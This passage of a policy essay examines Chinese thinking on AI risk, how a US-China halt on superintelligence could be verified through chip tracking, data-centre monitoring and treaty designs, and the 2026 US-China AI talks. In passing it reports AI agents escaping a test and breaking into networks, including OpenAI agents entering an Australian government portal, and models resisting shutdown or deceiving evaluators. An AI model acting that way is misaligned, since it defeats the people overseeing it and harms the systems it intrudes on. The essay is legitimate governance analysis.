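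*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three others in detail. Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. He wrote about a self-improving "superbrain" in 2015, and in 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. He has since argued that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. He has consistently expected AGI around 2045, which makes a halt less urgent.

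Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai laboratory, wants AI safety and capability to advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law" because equal progress would form a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, argues that a machine cannot become truly intelligent without some freedom to disobey humans. If he is right, better engineering will never give the Party a superintelligence that is both fully capable and fully obedient. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a reason to stress the danger.

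Such statements seem to be meant mostly for Chinese audiences, judging by where these three scientists made them. Many come from Chinese-language speeches to domestic audiences and have no English version. Some scientists may be seeking a reputation for foresight, and few will contradict the Party openly, but they have real freedom on questions the leadership has not settled. Scientists have probably had less room to call for a pause since state media began attacking American slowdown proposals in September 2026.

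Some institutions have acted on their stated concerns. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) reports the Shanghai laboratory's assessment of frontier risks, which the laboratory keeps revising. That work takes researchers and computing power away from other projects. Huang's academy, by contrast, has produced little safety research despite his warnings. The Shanghai laboratory's name also appears on the road map to recursive self-improvement.

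Scientists do have access to policymakers. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped TC260 draft the framework. Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing and Singapore. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, he said that Concordia takes part in national standards committees and advises government bodies, and that China's technology and policy circles are more closely intertwined than America's. Xi wrote to Yao in 2024 to praise his teaching, which is recognition that few scientists receive. But the influence we can trace is on vocabulary and safeguards. Huang signed a call for a pause in 2023, but no pause followed in China, even for a laboratory like his own.

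### What Chinese readers learn about Western warnings

AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes another way such ideas enter China. A GovAI fellow collected 61 mainland sources discussing four Western essays: Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology", and "AI 2027", a scenario of a US-China race to superintelligence. The fellow noted whether each source took a position and whether it mentioned competition between the two countries.

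Of the 61 sources, 85% summarised the essays without taking sides. "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay each drew more than 20 articles and probably over a million readers, while *Superintelligence Strategy* drew six articles. Only 43% of the sources mentioned US-China competition, although it is central to all four essays. The figure was 60% for coverage of "AI 2027" and 18% for coverage of Amodei's essay. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. The fellow attributes such cuts to individual editors, because the originals are freely available in China.

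The study shows that Chinese technology readers can easily find the argument that superintelligence might escape control, but not that they accept it. Sources can summarize an argument neutrally without endorsing it, and the sample contains only sources that chose to cover the essays. The state took little part in this coverage. *The Paper*, a state media outlet, covered two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. The fellow infers that Beijing had no coherent position on the subject, which left room for foreign ideas.

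That was in May 2026. The omissions made Amodei look like a worried scientist with no quarrel with China, and one popular account called him "gentle and elegant". CNA reported that by September, China Daily was calling his appeal for a slowdown part of a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Readers who learned of his warnings and his views on the Party at the same time would have had good reason to doubt the warnings.

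### How Western analysts read the evidence

Matt Sheehan is the analyst most closely associated with the view that Chinese concern is real and growing. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read the second version of the framework as a statement of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks, and find growing concern about loss of control. MIRI, which wants an international halt, goes further and presents Xi's speech as a sign that China wants to coordinate. MIRI's memo is a list of encouraging quotations and probably leaves out discouraging ones.

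The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, challenged this view in 2025, arguing that what Chinese regulators call AI safety is mainly political security. Its best evidence was a set of standards due to take effect that November. It said ten of the 17 companies behind a 2024 safety pledge had helped draft them. The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and require developers to test their models on at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly. In the project's own tests, chatbots from Zhipu and DeepSeek would not name any exchange programme for preserving Uyghur culture and praised government policy instead.

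Sheehan's evidence comes from what advisers write, while the China Media Project's comes from what companies must do to get a product approved. Judged by what was binding, the project had the stronger argument in 2025, because political censorship was compulsory and the passages on catastrophe were not. But its evidence cannot show that the concern about catastrophe is insincere. A Party that restricts what chatbots say about Taiwan also has reason to dislike AI that ignores orders. The project published its critique before the second framework, the agent guidelines and Xi's speech.

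Tse's position falls between them. He told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. He also described a survey which found that the Chinese public thinks AGI could threaten human existence but that its development should go ahead, because people expect the risk to be controllable. Official texts express much the same attitude. Tse's job is to promote dialogue between the two countries, which gives him some incentive to stress agreement, but he also has inside knowledge of the drafting committees.

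If Thibodeau is right that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, officials will prepare for misbehaving agents rather than for a system that nobody could ever switch off. The 2026 texts mostly fit this prediction, though the November *Qiushi* article is the main exception.

China has begun drafting a compulsory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which Tse says would be the first in the world. Its contents may soon show whose reading is closest. If it requires developers to prove that their models can't resist shutdown or deceive evaluators, the concern that Sheehan found in advisory papers will have legal force. If it mostly adds to the list of forbidden topics, the China Media Project will have been right about what Beijing is willing to enforce.

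## Whether a mutual commitment to halt would hold

Even if leaders in Beijing and Washington both feared losing control of superintelligence and preferred a mutual halt, they would need to believe each other's promises, both when they signed and for years afterwards. No court or police force can make a great power keep its word, so a halt would last only while each government expected to do better by keeping it than by breaking it.

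### Why a shared interest is not enough

The political scientist Robert Jervis described one obstacle in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours become less safe and arm in turn, even if nobody wants a war. Jervis argued that the danger is greatest when attack is easier than defence and preparations for the two look the same, so that even peaceful states have to plan for the worst.

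AI comes close to that case. ByteDance needs huge numbers of chips to answer questions from users of its Doubao models. It could use the same chips to train something far more capable, and a satellite photograph would look the same either way. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic, arguing that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and that verification has worked under those conditions in the past. That description fits a secret government programme better than it fits Alibaba, which talks of superintelligence while renting out its data centres. But inspectors inside a data centre might be able to tell whether chips were training a model or answering users' questions, so verification could remove much of this obstacle.

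James Fearon, who doubts that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, identified a harder problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war harms both sides, rivals should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. They may fight anyway if one is growing stronger and cannot credibly promise not to use its strength to demand more later. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and it can arise even if each side knows everything about the other.

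A halt on superintelligence would not stop the balance of power from shifting. Chinese factories would go on improving their chips, and after five years China might have a much better chance of winning a race than when it signed. An American researcher might discover a method that made superintelligence cheap to build. Today's leaders can promise not to break the agreement when such changes tempt them, but their successors will be the ones who face that temptation. Each side knows this about the other, which gives it some reason to race now. The agreement could itself shift power, since a list of data centres given to inspectors could also be used to choose targets for sabotage.

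### How likely detection has to be

A simple condition shows what inspection has to achieve. A state complies if

c ≥ (1 − d)G + dS

Here c is the value to a state of complying, d is the chance that its rival detects a breach in time to respond, G is the value of a successful breakout, and S is the value of what the state has left if caught. The right-hand side is the expected value of cheating. For the condition to hold, d must be at least (G − c) / (G − S).

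The numbers below are illustrative. If c is 0.5, G is 0.9 and S is 0.1, cheating is worth 0.9 − 0.8d, so the state complies if its rival has at least a 50% chance of catching it in time. Each of the other rows in the table changes one thing.

| Situation | c | G | S | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Hidden development costs 0.1 less | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 63% |
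| The rival responds weakly to a breach | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 67% |
| The agreement brings fewer benefits | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 75% |
| The cheat fears losing control of the result | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 20% |

Cheaper development raises both G and S, because a government that cheats pays for its secret project whether or not it is caught. The response to a breach matters as much as inspection does, because if S were above 0.5, a government would do better by cheating even if it were certain to be caught. Fear of the technology can partly replace inspection. A government convinced that any superintelligence would escape its control would comply even without inspection, and Tegmark expects China's government to be convinced of this.

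A faster breakout makes the inspectors' work harder. Suppose they have the same chance of finding a secret project every quarter. To have a 50% chance of finding it before it succeeds, they need a 16% chance each quarter if the project takes a year, 29% if it takes six months and 50% if it takes three. An agreement that stops both countries a few months short of superintelligence would therefore need far better inspection than one that stops them several years short.

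The country nearer to superintelligence when the halt began could finish building it sooner, so it would need closer watching. In the extended race model, the frontrunner was the one with reason to break a ban, though American debate concentrates on Chinese cheating. China would have at least as much reason to insist on seeing inside American data centres as the United States would to insist on seeing inside Chinese ones.

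### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects a substantial risk of cheating, because some governments may see a strategic benefit in it. It therefore looks for checks that do not depend on goodwill. The supply of chips is the easiest thing to check. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, including Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few can manufacture them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that this small supply chain makes it feasible to enforce hard limits on the computation that companies use to train and run AI.

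Inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory, but would need sales records for older ones. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, thinks investigators could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the group's latest proposal. Nvidia's chips are probably easier to find than Huawei's, because Huawei's records are in China, where the government could alter them.

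Electricity use is a useful cross-check on large sites. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a data centre with 100,000 chips draws 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A site with 1,000 chips draws only 1.4 megawatts, which could pass for ordinary use by a factory or university.

Counting chips does not show what they are used for. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) outlines workable ways to verify several kinds of AI agreement, starting from pessimistic assumptions about the difficulty. Detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons would face severe political obstacles. A halt on superintelligence should be easier to verify than limits on military drones, because the most powerful systems still come from large, fixed data centres.

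Inspectors could hinder training in a data centre, while still allowing it to run models, by removing the fast links between racks of chips and limiting the speed of the slower connection that remained. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires much less traffic between racks. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send one full update of a trillion-parameter model, assuming one byte per parameter. Ordinary training exchanges updates several times a minute.

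Inspectors could also record what goes in and out of a data centre, rerun a random sample of jobs on a computer they trust, and compare the results. If they reran one job in 100, an operator that had run 300 forbidden jobs would have only a 5% chance of going undetected. However, the trusted computer could leak the operator's secrets to the other government. Cryptographic proofs could avoid this risk but are still extremely slow to produce.

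Much of this equipment does not exist yet. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that monitoring devices for data centres could be ready in one to two years. Some components are still at an early stage. For example, inspectors might want to wipe a rack's memory regularly to stop it from training in secret between checks. When the engineering company Amodo Design tried to do this in a way that an outsider could verify, it needed about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Governments could pay for this work before they reach any agreement. The American think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

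Inspectors could gather information more cheaply by interviewing staff and rewarding whistleblowers, since a secret project would need many skilled researchers, any of whom might talk. This would probably work better in the United States, where employees of AI companies often speak to journalists, than in China. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret laboratory would risk prosecution for espionage, unless China changed its law as part of the agreement.

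### Why limits on computing power wear out

A limit on computation restrains AI capability only if algorithms do not become much more efficient. If researchers made training three times as efficient every year, after five years a training run at the legal limit would achieve what once required 243 times as much computation. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller data centres. Rendall and colleagues expect that algorithmic improvements will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, at which point counting chips would no longer help.

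Hidden chips also become more dangerous as research makes AI more efficient. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a government that hid 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion with it. If efficiency tripled every year, those chips could do in under four years what all of that government's chips can do today. If efficiency rose by 50% a year, they would take just over ten years. The estimate of more than a decade therefore depends on an agreement that also slows research.

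*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the proposal's authors, gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. Because the United States has 16 times as much computing power as China, that would be at least a twelfth of China's current total. The author puts the risk that a covert project, Chinese or American, overtakes the agreement at around 20%.

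Research is much harder to inspect than hardware, because a scientist can carry a new method across a border in their head. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the same proposal, estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under different rules. If nearly all research were public, about 67% of progress would leak. If researchers and auditors worked inside a secure site and published only edited reports, 47% would. Keeping them inside with almost no outside contact would cut the figure to 14%, but the public would have to trust a small group it could not question. These are rough guesses by people who acknowledge they are not security experts.

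The supplement recommends openness anyway, on the grounds that badly designed rules are a greater danger than secret projects. Thousands of outsiders could search the public records for signs of cheating, and a company would gain little from inventing a dangerous method that its rivals could copy at once. China would gain more than the United States from this arrangement, since it would get American methods legally. American companies would lose their main advantage over competitors.

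### Three proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from MIRI, comes closest to a ban. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and stop dangerous research until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risk. Members would track chips and check how their owners used them. They would respond to a breach with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, could sabotage or destroy the offender's AI hardware. Current, safe uses of AI would continue.

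China could keep most of its "AI Plus" plan under these terms, and it would no longer have to fear an American superintelligence. Zhipu, Alibaba and other companies would have to abandon their most ambitious work, and the government would have to disclose where its chips are. The last resort would worry Beijing, because the United States is better able to attack Chinese data centres than China is to attack American ones. But without a credible response to cheating, S would be high and inspection would not deter anyone.

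The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) would allow much more AI. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a verified deal to ban "runaway intelligence explosions" so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. The United States and China would move almost all their chips into licensed data centres that both could inspect. Companies would keep training models up to a capability limit that the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s, the governments would hold the limit at about the level of the most brilliant humans while they worked on how to control AI.

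The location of the data centres would create the penalty for a breach. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither could defend its data centres if the deal collapsed, so each would destroy them as it left. Both would then rely on smaller reserves of chips, in proportions that reflected the balance of power before the deal. This resembles deterrence by sabotage, except that each side would destroy its own property. Canada and Mongolia would also have to agree, and each superpower would have to trust that it could blow up its data centres before the other's troops arrived.

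*Introducing Plan A* argues that China would accept the plan because it is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a careful pause was unattractive to the trailing side because the leader would probably still win. Plan A avoids that problem by making the resulting AI available to everyone. China would give up independent control of nearly all its AI chips, and the United States would give up its lead. The American concession may be harder to obtain.

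William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, proposes a much smaller commitment in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). The United States would pause frontier development for one month once an expert panel decided that AI had crossed agreed capability thresholds, and would invite other countries to draft treaties on the problems of an intelligence explosion. Countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates, though MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still make the final decisions. If China paused too, it would gain a voice in the treaties but lose a month in which it might have caught up.

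| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | MacAskill's convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Large training runs and dangerous research, until they are safe | AI above a shared ceiling, and superintelligence until about 2040 | Frontier development, for one month |
| Who checks | Member states | American and Chinese auditors | Undecided |
| After a breach | Sanctions, with sabotage or force as a last resort | Both sides destroy their exposed data centres | Undecided |
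| What China gains | Safety from an American superintelligence | A tie, and access to American methods | A voice in later treaties |
| What China gives up | Frontier research and secrecy about its chips | Independent control of its chips | A month of catching up |

MacAskill's convention requires little, so neither side would be strongly tempted to cheat during the month. The commitment problem would come afterwards, because if the United States resumed development and soon had overwhelming power, nothing would oblige it to honour the treaties. MacAskill answers that Washington might choose to comply, or that the treaties could require joint development from then on. Forethought itself says it is unclear whether enforcement would work.

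MIRI's draft and Plan A make opposite trade-offs. MIRI's draft would hold back both chips and research, making a breakout slow, so the agreement could work with a lower detection rate. But it would also deny both countries the benefits of better AI, which might weaken their reasons to stay in. Plan A would preserve those benefits, but it would also fill the world with chips that could restart the race at high speed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* concedes that a collapse could then leave the world in more danger than if no slowdown had happened.

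Its author cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 7% annually, and the slowdown would have a one-in-eight chance of lasting 30 years. A halt that works for a decade might be enough if researchers used the time to learn how to control superintelligence. A lasting ban would have to be much more durable than the forecasters think an agreement can be.

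Critics of Plan A argue that it solves the easier problem, monitoring, but not the harder political one. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the plan's own writers give it only a 3% to 15% chance of happening. He thinks monitoring cannot produce the political change the plan depends on. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how each government would watch the other's computers but contains no procedure for making decisions.

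That gap would matter the first time the two governments disagreed about raising the ceiling. If either could block an increase, the one that benefited more from delay could hold the other back indefinitely, and the side held back would start to compare c with G. If one could overrule the other, the agreement would no longer protect the weaker party. MIRI's draft reduces this difficulty by stopping dangerous development, but its members would still have to agree on when development was safe enough to resume.

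### Whether China's promise would bind

Some proposals depend on institutions that China does not have. *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models and relies on national regulators that are independent of political decisions. Chinese regulators answer to the Party. They can punish a company severely when the leadership wants them to, as they did with Ant Group, but they could not expose a secret project that the leadership had approved.

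Provincial officials are a separate risk to a halt, since a successful AI company brings them investment and prestige. Under the national air pollution plan of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect local industry. That changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. China's central government can therefore make local officials comply if it cares enough to enforce the rules directly. The Party's control over companies would help it enforce a halt on superintelligence, as long as its leaders wanted the halt to work.

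Foreign inspectors looking for a secret AI project would need access to places that China had not offered for inspection, perhaps including military sites. China already admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, but as a recognised nuclear weapons state it chooses which civilian sites to offer. Chen Yixin, the security minister, has named the theft of state secrets as one of the main dangers of AI, so he would probably see AI inspections as an opportunity for spies. Officials who worried about hidden vulnerabilities in Nvidia's H200 would also be suspicious of American monitoring devices attached to Chinese chips.

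Some of these objections have practical answers. Each country could build its own monitoring devices and let the other take apart a random sample of them. Inspectors could measure electricity use and network traffic without reading users' messages. These arrangements would also protect American secrets from Chinese inspectors. If Beijing rejected even the methods that reveal the least, observers could reasonably conclude that it did not want a verifiable halt.

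### Whether America's promise would last

Beijing has equally good reason for doubt, because American policy changes with the president. In a 2015 deal that China also signed, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits, and the deal failed even though verification had worked.

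A treaty approved by the Senate would be more durable than an executive agreement, but a president could still withdraw from it. In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved 30 years earlier, after giving the six months' notice it required. The length of the notice period would be critical in a treaty on superintelligence. A country that could finish a system in three months could give lawful notice and win the race before the six months ended, unless inspections continued until the last day.

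Washington would also have to control its own companies, and so far it has mostly just asked them to cooperate. American laboratories have more computing power than their Chinese rivals and would lose more money from a halt, so they would lobby every new Congress to end it. China has fewer changes of government, but Xi faces no election or independent court that could hold him to an agreement, and nobody knows what his successor will want. A crisis unrelated to AI could also lead either side to abandon a halt. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, because of tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. A confrontation over Taiwan could similarly lead China or the United States to suspend an AI agreement.

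The failure of the Baruch Plan shows that the order of concessions can also defeat an agreement. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed before the controls began, and neither side would go first. A halt would be easier in that respect because nobody has a superintelligence to give up. But engineers might need a year or two to finish the monitoring equipment, and American companies could keep training better models during that time. China would then be submitting to inspection while its rival pulled further ahead.

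To avoid this, both countries could stop their largest training runs on the day they signed and rely at first on crude checks such as chip counts, electricity use and interviews with staff. They could then add more intrusive inspections in stages, with both governments opening a few data centres at the same time. A side that found its rival cheating at an early stage would have revealed little and lost perhaps a few months. That would still be a serious loss if superintelligence were only a few months away, so the staged approach works best if it starts early.

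## What the US-China talks of 2026 show about acceptable agreements

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI each time. They agreed that their governments would talk about its risks and warn each other of serious incidents. Neither government has publicly proposed a halt on superintelligence to the other. But China accepted some ideas during the year and attacked others, and these reactions are better evidence of what it might sign than its general statements about AI.

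### A cooperation organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. China first proposed it only a year earlier (Gokce 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). At a summit in South Korea in autumn 2025, Xi promoted it as a body that could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community" (Dawn, *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*).

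The official summary, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes an independent body based in Shanghai that will promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". It mentions no limits on what members may build, no inspections and no penalties. The practical benefits are mostly help for poorer countries. The day after the signing, Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

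The organisation shows that Beijing will sign an AI treaty quickly when it has drafted the terms and has to give up little. It also shows that Beijing prefers to work in a large group of countries, many of them poorer than China, where China is the main supplier of technology. It is almost no evidence of whether China would restrain its own companies.

Washington objects to this kind of forum on principle. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. In November Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to the American broadcaster VOA. China wants the United Nations to have the central role. For now, both governments accept only direct talks with each other. A treaty negotiated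 through the Shanghai organisation would probably leave out the United States, which has the most capable AI.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking AI companies to slow down, under the slogan "pace the frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI supported him. Amodei also wanted Washington to tighten its controls on chip exports and crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, he wanted these measures because he thought a Chinese advantage in AI could "pose grave danger" to the world.

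He therefore wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China, according to the state newspaper Global Times, citing Reuters (Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Combined with the controls he wanted on China, this was a worse deal for Beijing than the careful pause in the race model, because the controls would also have made it harder for China to catch up.

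Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, replied on Monday 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance and serve nobody's interests. He called for "open and inclusive" development. He did not say that the danger was imaginary or that slowing down would be wrong in itself. On the same day, Chinese regulators published their own warning about self-improving AI.

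China Daily's editorial that day compared the companies' plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", and argued that a safety framework without China was "not quite global". It also endorsed the coming talks with Washington, and said the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone. The editorial therefore objected to who had written the rules and whom they favoured, but left room for rules that China had helped to write.

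Global Times printed two articles with slightly different implications. In Chen's article, Xin Qiang of Fudan University objected to unequal terms, saying that governance should not "lock in existing technological advantages". In the second, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down and that they all wanted others to do so "while they keep running". The article also reported that Chinese experts thought Americans who wanted a slowdown and Americans who opposed one had the same aim of containing China. Anyone who believes this would be suspicious of a fair offer too. These analysts do not negotiate for China, but editors at a Party newspaper chose to print their views.

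The American government was no keener. On 13 September Trump dismissed people who warned about AI as "very negative forces" and said that whoever wins the AI race "wins", though he did want "guardrails". Two days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the country could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that laboratories should answer for what they build but that America had to stay ahead.

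Amodei had no authority to negotiate for the United States, and the officials who did rejected his idea of a slowdown within days. Because the United States was not offering a slowdown, Beijing gave up nothing by turning it down and would have gained little by accepting.

### The September summit

Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials had held no such talks since a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called the two-year gap remarkable given how fast the technology had changed.

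The United States had sent technical experts to the Geneva meeting, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes the difference to what each side wanted. China treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change, while the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

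In 2026 both governments assigned talks on AI to their trade negotiators, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. The two met in New York on 20 September for trade talks and also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Stan reported that the Americans proposed a system of alerts there for AI incidents that threaten national security. Beijing accepted the proposal within a week. This is the clearest case in 2026 of China agreeing to an American proposal about AI, and the terms were the same for both sides.

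After Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese wording from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
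| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreement to use the term "super intelligence" | Listed as a result | Not listed |

Apart from the terminology, the two accounts match closely, which suggests that the negotiators had agreed on a text. The text is modest. AI came seventh of eight items on the Chinese list, and the governments promised to exchange views and set up a channel, but not to act on the risks they discussed.

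They also did not define what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which events would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

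These details will determine whether the channel is useful. Suppose an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, much as OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and might mistake it for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, pointed out that neither government has a clear way to reassure the other in such a case. A prompt warning would help, but it would also reveal that an American laboratory had lost control of its agents, and perhaps how, so a government might wait to see whether its rival noticed. The rival would have to consider whether the claim of an accident was a cover story for spying.

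Some people close to the Chinese side seem to want firmer rules. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, says the channel must not remain a verbal promise. It calls for agreement on which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, with consequences for a government that fails to report. It also calls on the two countries to define "major risk" and decide which model behaviours count as serious loss of control. Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that time had been short in September and that the specifics would wait until November. The commentary, which is not an official proposal, asks for more than either government has promised.

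On 26 September Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot." He may have been referring to his critics at home, whom he had attacked two weeks earlier, so the remark is poor evidence that Xi had asked for a slowdown. He put the American lead at a year or more, longer than most of the measurements, and said he was "not looking to open it up". That would seem to rule out foreign inspectors in American data centres, and therefore any halt that China could verify.

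Two days later Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Bessent suggested that future talks might cover responses to AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government. Neither government's list included those topics.

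### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations slightly before the November summit. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He said they would also discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology.

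China Daily replied on 12 November in a Chinese-language editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险*. It welcomed the dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. Four days later the Commerce Department tightened those restrictions again. According to Brookings, the two governments have to settle, among other questions, how the talks relate to chip controls. Beijing did not make ending the controls a condition for talking, but it may well make easing them one of its conditions for any agreement that demands more of China than talks do.

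Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and three people gave different accounts of what they had agreed about AI.

Xi's statement was the most general. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, he told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). He had used almost the same words about human control in Shanghai in July.

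The next day, Trump announced "joint guardrails" without describing them (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if the regulations would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He repeated that "whoever wins SI wins".

Bessent's version was the most specific. He told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. Later in the interview he said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first rule would forbid a general to approve an operation and then let drones choose their own targets, but the second would allow it. Centrum.cz's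 *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike.

VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. China's account mentioned human control but no limits on military systems. The White House had not published its own account by the day after the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Eight days after Bessent spoke, neither government had explained how the rule would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

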